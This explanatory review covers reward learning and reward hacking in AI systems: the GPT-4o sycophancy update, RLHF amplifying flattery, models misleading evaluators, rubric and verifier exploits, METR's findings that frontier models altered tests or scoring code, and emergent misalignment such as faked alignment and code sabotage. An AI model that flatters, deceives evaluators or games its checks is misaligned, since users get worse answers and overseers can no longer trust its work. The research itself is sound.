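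Real comparisons would also be hard to make. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs in most tasks, partly because earlier research found that adding up the rewards in a short clip predicts people's choices poorly. In the pandemic task, a judge would have to compare two 192-day histories. At one minute per comparison, a single round would take 104 hours. Each insulin comparison covers almost a week of treatment, so judging it probably requires a doctor. The researchers say that collecting so many expert judgements would be too expensive.

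Cao and colleagues ran a small test with people. Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 comparisons. Agents with a corrected reward learned faster and succeeded more often than those with a reward learned from scratch. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the test is weak evidence of how people would judge on their own.

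### Combining a written reward with comparisons

The tomato garden is a good argument against choosing strictly between writing a reward and learning one. The written reward already counted each tomato only once, a rule that a model trained from scratch had failed to learn from 1,800 comparisons. The designer had overlooked the sprinkler, but this was easy to correct by comparing a run that ended there with one that watered a few tomatoes. Inverse reward design also keeps the information in a written reward, but it does not use such comparisons.

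The best combination depends on what the designer already has. If there is a good policy to start from, a constraint may be enough, and it needs no comparisons. If the written reward is informative but badly wrong in places, repairing it looks like the better choice, at least if the judges can see what is wrong. Learning a reward from scratch makes most sense when nobody can write down anything useful.

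Comparisons can also help a designer choose between written rewards before anyone fits a model to the comparisons. In a user study reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than chance. They chose better when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with a set of preferences, and most liked having the score. A designer could use the same comparisons first to pick the most promising written reward and then to correct it.

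## Chat assistants trained on human approval

Nobody can write down a useful reward for a chat assistant. A good answer about a tax form has little in common with a good answer to somebody whose father has just died, and no formula covers both. Liu and colleagues point out that there is rarely a single correct answer to imitate for qualities such as politeness, tone and harmlessness, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a person asks two models who the president of South Africa is. One names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date, and the person prefers this answer.

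Developers train assistants on comparisons like this one, using much the same method as for the models that summarised Reddit posts. Training therefore rewards an assistant for whatever people approve of. People approve of correct and useful answers, but they also like to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels even when this conflicts with the facts or good judgement.

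### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

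OpenAI published two explanations within days. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a system outage. The longer one explains that ChatGPT's training combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and fresher data were used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

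Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while praise scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, criticism scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.66. At 50%, praise scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. The order reverses at a weight of about 36%, even though the signals themselves haven't changed.

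OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it changed, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part", with user feedback "likely" amplifying the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports the obvious experiment of training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

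OpenAI's tests failed to catch the problem partly because they measured something similar to the reward. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. The model did well, as expected of one trained to collect thumbs-ups. It also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

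Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards concern testing. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when user trials look good, to give expert testers more weight, and to offer some users early access. The main change to the reward is that OpenAI will weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, as it said in the shorter account. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate reaction, but it still measures approval.

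### How approval turns into flattery

A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may have understood the answer fully and be truthfully reporting that it was pleasant. The mistake is to treat that report as a measure of how good the answer was. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a different case, because the people who approved of it were wrong about what had happened.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes sycophancy worse. They assume ideal training with the usual penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. Such training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.5 higher than every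 correction. Agreement rises to 54% when τ is 0.5, and to 76% when the penalty is weaker, at τ = 0.25. If corrections got the higher reward, the same training would make agreement rarer.

Such a gap in reward comes from the comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. But a majority for agreement is not enough to create it, because the Bradley-Terry formula works with the logarithm of the odds. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the error there is dangerous. The average is

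0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09,

so a reward model that fits these choices will on average favour correction. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On these prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers led to more agreement as the number of answers grew, and on the others it led to less. An assistant trained on these reward models would therefore learn to confirm many of its users' mistakes, even though correction scored higher on most prompts.

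The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to mark down an answer that corrects it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up data is particularly risky, because users rate answers to their own questions, whereas hired annotators can judge answers to other people's.

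Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, 0.5 points is the smallest penalty that would keep agreement at 30%. But developers would need a program that detects such agreement, and training could then favor agreement that the detector misses.

Approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. These models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's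 right", but every later version gave in more often than the text-predicting model it came from. Models began giving in more often when they were trained to imitate good answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

These were multiple-choice tests with short replies, so they provide little evidence about praise for a bad business plan. But they are good evidence that the reward is not the only cause. The explanations may also be connected, because some of the answers that models are trained to imitate come from existing assistants, which may have learned the habit from training on human approval.

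### Convincing people without being right

An outsider can usually recognise flattery, but a wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) tested whether training on approval produces more such answers, using two tasks with known correct results.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

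The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They did not have enough human data to fit a reward model for programming, so they gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The programming result therefore comes from a written reward that imitates human evaluators.

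| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to read but often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

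Guessing between two answers produces errors half the time, so the evaluators in the reading task were not much better than chance even at the start. A reward based on such judgements contains little information about which answer is right.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports a further problem in the code. During training, the program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check the reading model's arguments against the passage.

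Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model. The code had cut off roughly a third of the programming model's prompts, but the researchers did not retrain that model or repeat the study with human evaluators.

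In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replies that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long text. The second argument is reasonable, but the original paper mentioned neither limitation and presented its method as standard practice. The study shows what can happen when the reward gives almost no information about correctness, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The programming result is less affected, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cut prompts explained most of it.

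### Writing the standard down in words

The main reply to these problems is to stop asking whether people like an answer and to state what a good answer should be. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used one fixed list of principles for all tasks, which a language model applied. Newer methods use a separate *rubric* for each question, a list of criteria with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

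reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight.

A rubric for a question about a painkiller might give 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for not inventing a source. An answer that states the dose and invents no source, but does not explain when to see a doctor, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

A rubric's list of criteria is a written reward, which people can read, dispute and correct. But a language model judges whether an answer meets a criterion such as "explains when to see a doctor", and that judgement is learned. A rubric can therefore leave something out, as written rewards do, and the model can score an answer wrongly, as reward models do. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as true quality plus the judge's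 biases plus random error. The biases include favouring long and sycophantic answers, so training with a rubric can still reward flattery.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two kinds of fault. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and compared the judges' decisions with those of a panel of three of the best language models available. The weak judge agreed with the panel on about 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong judge on 92%. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria for which a model had just begun to receive credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

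The judges' typical mistakes were giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion and accepting a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. The strong and weak judges made much the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain.

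The rubrics were also flawed. When the panel used them to compare answers to the medical questions, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 86% of prompts. When it judged the answers as a whole, it preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so, as in the boat race, the model was rewarded for collecting items and hardly penalised for anything else it did. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

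All the judges in this comparison were language models, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting. It would be useful to know which version doctors prefer. Still, the same panel reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubrics, so the rubrics left out something that otherwise affected the panel's judgments.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step, and finds that ignoring 30 to 50% of them works best. This simple remedy makes any particular set of criteria harder to exploit, but it is only partial because it can't add criteria that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that a poor answer can get full marks under a rubric written directly by a language model, and tries to expose such weaknesses while the rubric is being written.

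### Critics that padded their criticism

A judge that has to explain its verdict can still reach the right one for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20 to 30% of leading judges' correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. A judge choosing the better of two answers can easily be right by luck, and training that rewards only the verdict will reinforce the bad reasoning too.

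Wang and colleagues therefore gave judges an extra reward if their critique made the same main points as one written by a person. This improved the judges' accuracy on all seven tests. An assistant trained with the new judge also won 52% of comparisons with one trained with an ordinary judge, and lost 39%.

The judges soon learned to exploit the extra reward. At first, the reward depended on how many of the person's points the critique covered, so the judges learned to write too many criticisms. Their reward went up, but their results on other tests got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized criticisms the person had not made. In long training runs, the judges then began to repeat the same criticisms. Presumably each repetition counted as another match, which would raise the share of criticisms that matched. If a critique makes one criticism that matches and one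 that doesn't, the share is 50%, but if it makes the matching one nine times, the share is 90%.

In response, the researchers instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first. The problem could have happened even if the human critiques were correct, because the fault was in how the program compared them with the judge's.

### What better-informed evaluators would change

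Some of these faults exist because the evaluator lacks information, and supplying it helps a great deal. Restoring the passages was probably the main reason accuracy rose to 72% in the reading task. By the end of training, the share of undeserved new credit with a stronger judge was roughly a third of that with the weak judge. But the strong judge still made mistakes, and an assistant that was more capable or trained for longer might exploit them further. This fits the earlier experiments on overoptimisation, in which larger reward models delayed the decline in true reward without preventing it. Better evaluators therefore seem to let training go further before the fault appears, which may be enough if training stops before that point.

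Better information would do less to reduce the flattery in GPT-4o, because users who press thumbs-up when they enjoy praise already know that they enjoyed it. To avoid rewarding flattery, a developer has to ask a different question, such as whether the advice turned out to be good, or ask someone other than the person being praised. A rubric has the same limitation, because even a perfect judge can score only the criteria it lists.

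Cost is another obstacle. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people supplied the correct answers after reading the passages without a time limit. So people were able to judge these answers, but judgements this careful are too expensive to collect for every answer in training. A reward model therefore has to extrapolate from a small number of them, or from a larger number of hasty ones.

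## Coding and reasoning models: the return to written checks

A program can check some answers without a person reading them. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code on test inputs and check the output. Such a program is a *verifier*, and the reward it returns, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, is a *verifiable reward*. Developers now use verifiable rewards to train language models to solve hard problems and write software. Because developers write these rewards instead of learning them, they are returning to the approach that reward learning was meant to replace.

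In a common version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier scores each one. Training then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. All four passing answers get the same advantage, however the model arrived at them. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

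### Why DeepSeek preferred rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its R1-Zero model without human-written examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

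The researchers decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models get hacked during large-scale training. They add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Retraining on fresh feedback was the remedy that worked best in the Atari experiments, so if it takes too much computing power, a learned reward loses one of its main advantages.

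Researchers wrote the rewards for coding and reasoning models because models exploited learned ones. This is compatible with the 2017 case for learning rewards, which researchers made because agents exploited written ones. That case starts from the claim that designers cannot measure what they want, which is much less true of a maths problem with a known answer than of a backflip or a conversation.

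DeepSeek still used learned rewards for the final model, R1, where it had no reliable rule. The researchers trained one reward model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. They kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones. They trained a second reward model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last training stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Over this stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. A language model does the scoring in that test, so part of the gain may reflect scoring tendencies it shares with the reward model.

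*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of reward hacking, a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The run is a clear case of a learned reward damaging reasoning, but it is weak evidence about reward models built to judge mathematics or code, because this one was trained to judge helpfulness on questions that required no reasoning.

The written rules used to train R1-Zero didn't penalize mixing languages, and the model mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. For R1, the researchers added a written reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding results, but the researchers kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

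### What the program does not check

A test suite tries only some of the possible inputs, so it is not an exact check on code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers for both mathematics and code as exact, but it also cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of real software problems, accept an incorrect fix.

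The gap is wider when the program checks only part of what the user asked for. If a user requests an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but can't judge the explanation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4. The answer passed the program's check, but language models that judged its quality gave it 2 out of 10. Without the condition about numbers, the same model's answer scored 9.33.

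Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Across five model configurations, the average score for satisfying the conditions rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues tried adding a reward for answers that were likely under the original model given only the request. The models then produced repetitive text, which is very likely but useless. A bonus limited to a middle range of likelihood worked better, raising the condition score to 34.64 and keeping quality at 4.59. The bonus comes from what a neural network has learned about ordinary answers, so the repaired reward is partly written and partly learned.

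Some answers can't be checked by running tests at all. A failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no number of successful tests proves that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a program was correct. The reward paid an amount b whenever the model said "correct", without checking. It paid r for saying "buggy", but only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty about a buggy program pays better on average when

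p × r > b.

One of their coding models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. No run above this threshold ended with the model calling nearly everything correct. However, a very high reward for finding bugs caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Although the designers could check every counterexample perfectly, they still had to choose the right reward for an answer of "correct", which they had no way to verify.

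### METR's tests of frontier models

These faults resemble the racing boat's, in that the verifier works as written but omits something. Models that can edit files and run programs can also interfere with the verifier. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found many such cases in tasks involving software development and AI research. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the answer theirs would be compared with. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was told to write a fast program. It returned a result that the scoring program had already computed, and disrupted the measurement of the program's running time.

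The rates varied widely between tasks. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two collections of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on the other, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model is shown the entire scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

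METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners agent, which knew nothing about boats or races and so could not have known what its designers wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for one of the hacks followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. This weakens one hope behind reward learning, because a model may have learned a good deal about what people want and still act against it if its training rewarded something else.

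Telling o3 what the user wanted did not help much either. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% when METR also asked for methods the designer had probably intended. That difference, 16 runs against 19, could easily be chance, but it shows no sign of improvement. The wording may matter, though. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week student project, o3 hacked in ten out of ten runs, and in three out of ten after the author added an instruction with more detail about the situation.

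The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests. METR explains the hacking as a habit that the models learned in training, where it was rewarded, and carried over to similar tasks. This is plausible, but METR could observe only the finished models, not their training. METR also warns that it probably missed some hacks, because each of its two detection methods found some that the other did not.

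### Cheating rates in 2026

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one, so they did not have to rely on human or automated judges. For instance, a file hidden among others might contain the solution to a puzzle. Of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.4 used the loopholes least, in 8.5% of runs on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast used them most, in 28.5%. GPT-5-Codex, also from OpenAI, used them in 23.3%, so models from the same company can differ widely. In a separate experiment with five models, hacking mostly became more common as the puzzles got harder.

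In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the same idea to 89 realistic programming tasks. They added a folder containing each task's solution and tests, and counted the runs in which an agent opened these files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
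| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning was that a loophole might exist and that the agent should avoid using it. This is the most realistic condition, since a developer who knew about a particular loophole could usually remove it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not reduce it for Gemini.

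The figures without a warning probably overstate deliberate cheating, because a note in the folder explained that the files were there to validate the benchmark but did not forbid anyone to open them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had, and offered to start again without them. Opening the folder after an explicit instruction not to is much harder to excuse. However, the monitoring misses every loophole the researchers did not plant.

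How often a model hacks depends on the test, so none of these percentages measures its honesty in general. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models in their programming study two other tests of reward hacking. In one, the models could pass only by satisfying tests that contradicted the instructions, and they did so in 78% to 100% of cases. In the other, they hacked at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four when the solution was in a folder, but least often when the tests contradicted the instructions.

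### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether cheating on programming tests leads to anything worse than a broken program, which the user will usually notice. They gave a model information about ways to hack, through extra training documents or instructions, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be hacked.

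The model learned to hack its reward. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to hack, but most of the other misconduct did not appear. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to hack against its instructions learns that it is the kind of system that does what it should not, while a model permitted to hack does not learn this. The reward function was the same in both cases, so the harm depended on more than which behaviour the verifier rewarded.

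The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the information about hacks and chose vulnerable tasks. It still gives developers a reason to worry about loopholes in a verifier, even when the hacks do little damage. Changing the instructions is an easy precaution, but it does not stop the hacking.

### What training on a verifier adds

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice and changed only the verifier. This is a better test of where hacking comes from than comparing finished models, which differ in too many ways. Each task describes several trains, some going east and some west, and the model must give a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". One verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the example,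 so a model can pass by listing the directions ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west").

Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and leaving everything else the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the list refers to trains that no longer exist. When they trained a model with the original verifier, the gap between its scores on the original and the renamed trains began to grow midway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed close to zero when they trained the same model with renamed trains in the verifier.

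They also tested finished models. GPT-5 and other models trained on verifiable rewards used lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others without such training never did. Together, the models produced 40 lists on the test's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. These comparisons are consistent with the training experiment, though the models also differ in age, size and data. The remedy is unusually simple here because a correct rule never depends on a train's name. Most programming tasks have no equally simple change that makes every shortcut fail while every real solution still works.

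*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens before reinforcement learning starts. Its models had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and could edit both the file with the problem and the file that tested the answer. The models were rewarded if the test passed, and the researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic was right. When trained directly on this reward, only two of the eight models learned to cheat, while the rest got better at arithmetic.

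Developers often begin by training a model to imitate solutions from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which the filter could not remove because they had passed. After imitating these solutions, several models that had previously learned honestly began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them reached cheating rates of 80 to 90% during training, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated.

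The examples also influenced how the models cheated. A model that had imitated o4-mini changed the test so that it always passed, while one that had learned to cheat by itself changed the target to a number it could reach. When the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 but replaced more of the honest ones with cheats, the models started cheating earlier, so the effect did not come from imitation in general. MIRI describes a similar but harmless case at OpenAI, in which a reward model favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and later models learned the habit from those models' answers.

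### Created or inherited

Helff and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier directly causes hacking. Khalifa and colleagues found that most of their models needed examples first, which reinforcement learning then amplified. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tried to explain this disagreement. Another study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), compared weak and strengthened test suites for code. According to Li, Pandey and Chen, its results suggest that a trained model's wrong programs are ones the original model already wrote.

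The theory favours the view that a trained model inherits its tendency to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts from the starting model. As in the analysis of sycophancy, ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. A correct answer and a wrong but accepted one both get a reward of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose a model's answers are initially 30% correct, 10% wrong but accepted, and 60% rejected. If training eliminates the rejected answers, 75% will be correct and 25% wrong but accepted.

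Errors make up a quarter of accepted answers both before and after training, so the model has inherited its hacking. But it now hacks in 25% of its answers instead of 10%, which a user could reasonably call amplification. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what to count. That can't explain all of it, because some of Khalifa and colleagues' models switched from correct solutions to cheating, and in this theory correct answers never become rarer.

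Li and colleagues looked for the cause in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every answer. It learned 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each one, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier mistakes constant. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but raised it to 16% when all 64 shared one.

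This happens because all 64 problems share one set of parameters. If the verifier accepts 07 for only one problem, training on that problem makes the model more likely to answer 07, but each time the model tries 07 on one of the other 63, training makes that answer less likely. If the verifier accepts 07 for all 64, training on every problem makes it more likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

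The increase to 16% is uncertain because the ten runs varied widely and half of them ended below the starting value. But when the training steps were three times as large, the share of errors rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. So how far wrong answers spread also depends on settings unrelated to the verifier.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about larger models, and it fits the other studies quite well. Disabling a test works on every arithmetic problem, and listing the trains works on every set of trains, so training should reinforce both habits. An incorrect program that passes one problem's weak tests usually doesn't help with the next problem. If the hypothesis is right, developers should first fix the loopholes that work on almost every problem. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of the verifier's mistakes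 led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

### Which mistakes do damage

Arunkumar and colleagues compared different kinds of mistakes in a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model must explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can work out every correct explanation.

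The true reward is high if the model names all the features that mattered and no others. Suppose three mattered and the model names eight, including those three. Its recall is 1, because it missed nothing, and its precision is 3/8. The standard way to combine the two is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55,

compared with 1 for naming exactly the right three.

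One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. During training, its reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, naming about eight features on average by the end. Training on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

Other flaws had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision gave nearly every answer full marks. In 137 of 150 training steps, the model learned nothing because all the answers in a group had the same reward, and its explanations did not improve. A verifier that could not tell a few closely related features apart did no harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

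The researchers could largely predict these outcomes before training by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations of known quality, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The first kind of damage appeared in all ten repeat runs, but in three of them it was small enough to be chance, and its size varied too much to predict. The models were small (about 4 billion parameters), and few real tasks have a true reward that a computer can calculate. But testing a verifier before training on it is useful for other tasks too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this for code and similar tasks by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails.

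### Auditing the verifier

During training, the reward gives little warning of hacking. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) distinguish the share of answers that the verifier accepts from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the first rises from 50% to 60% and the second from 10% to 30%, correct accepted answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total, while the reward rises by a fifth. Hacking can also build on itself, because each training step reinforces it more when hacks make up a larger share of the accepted answers.

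Moya and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from the training record alone whether this is happening. The record contains the questions, the answers and the verifier's decisions, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacking without also reducing correct answers. The proof assumes that nothing else is known about what a correct answer looks like. In practice, a reader can often use such knowledge to recognise a blatant hack, as METR's staff did.

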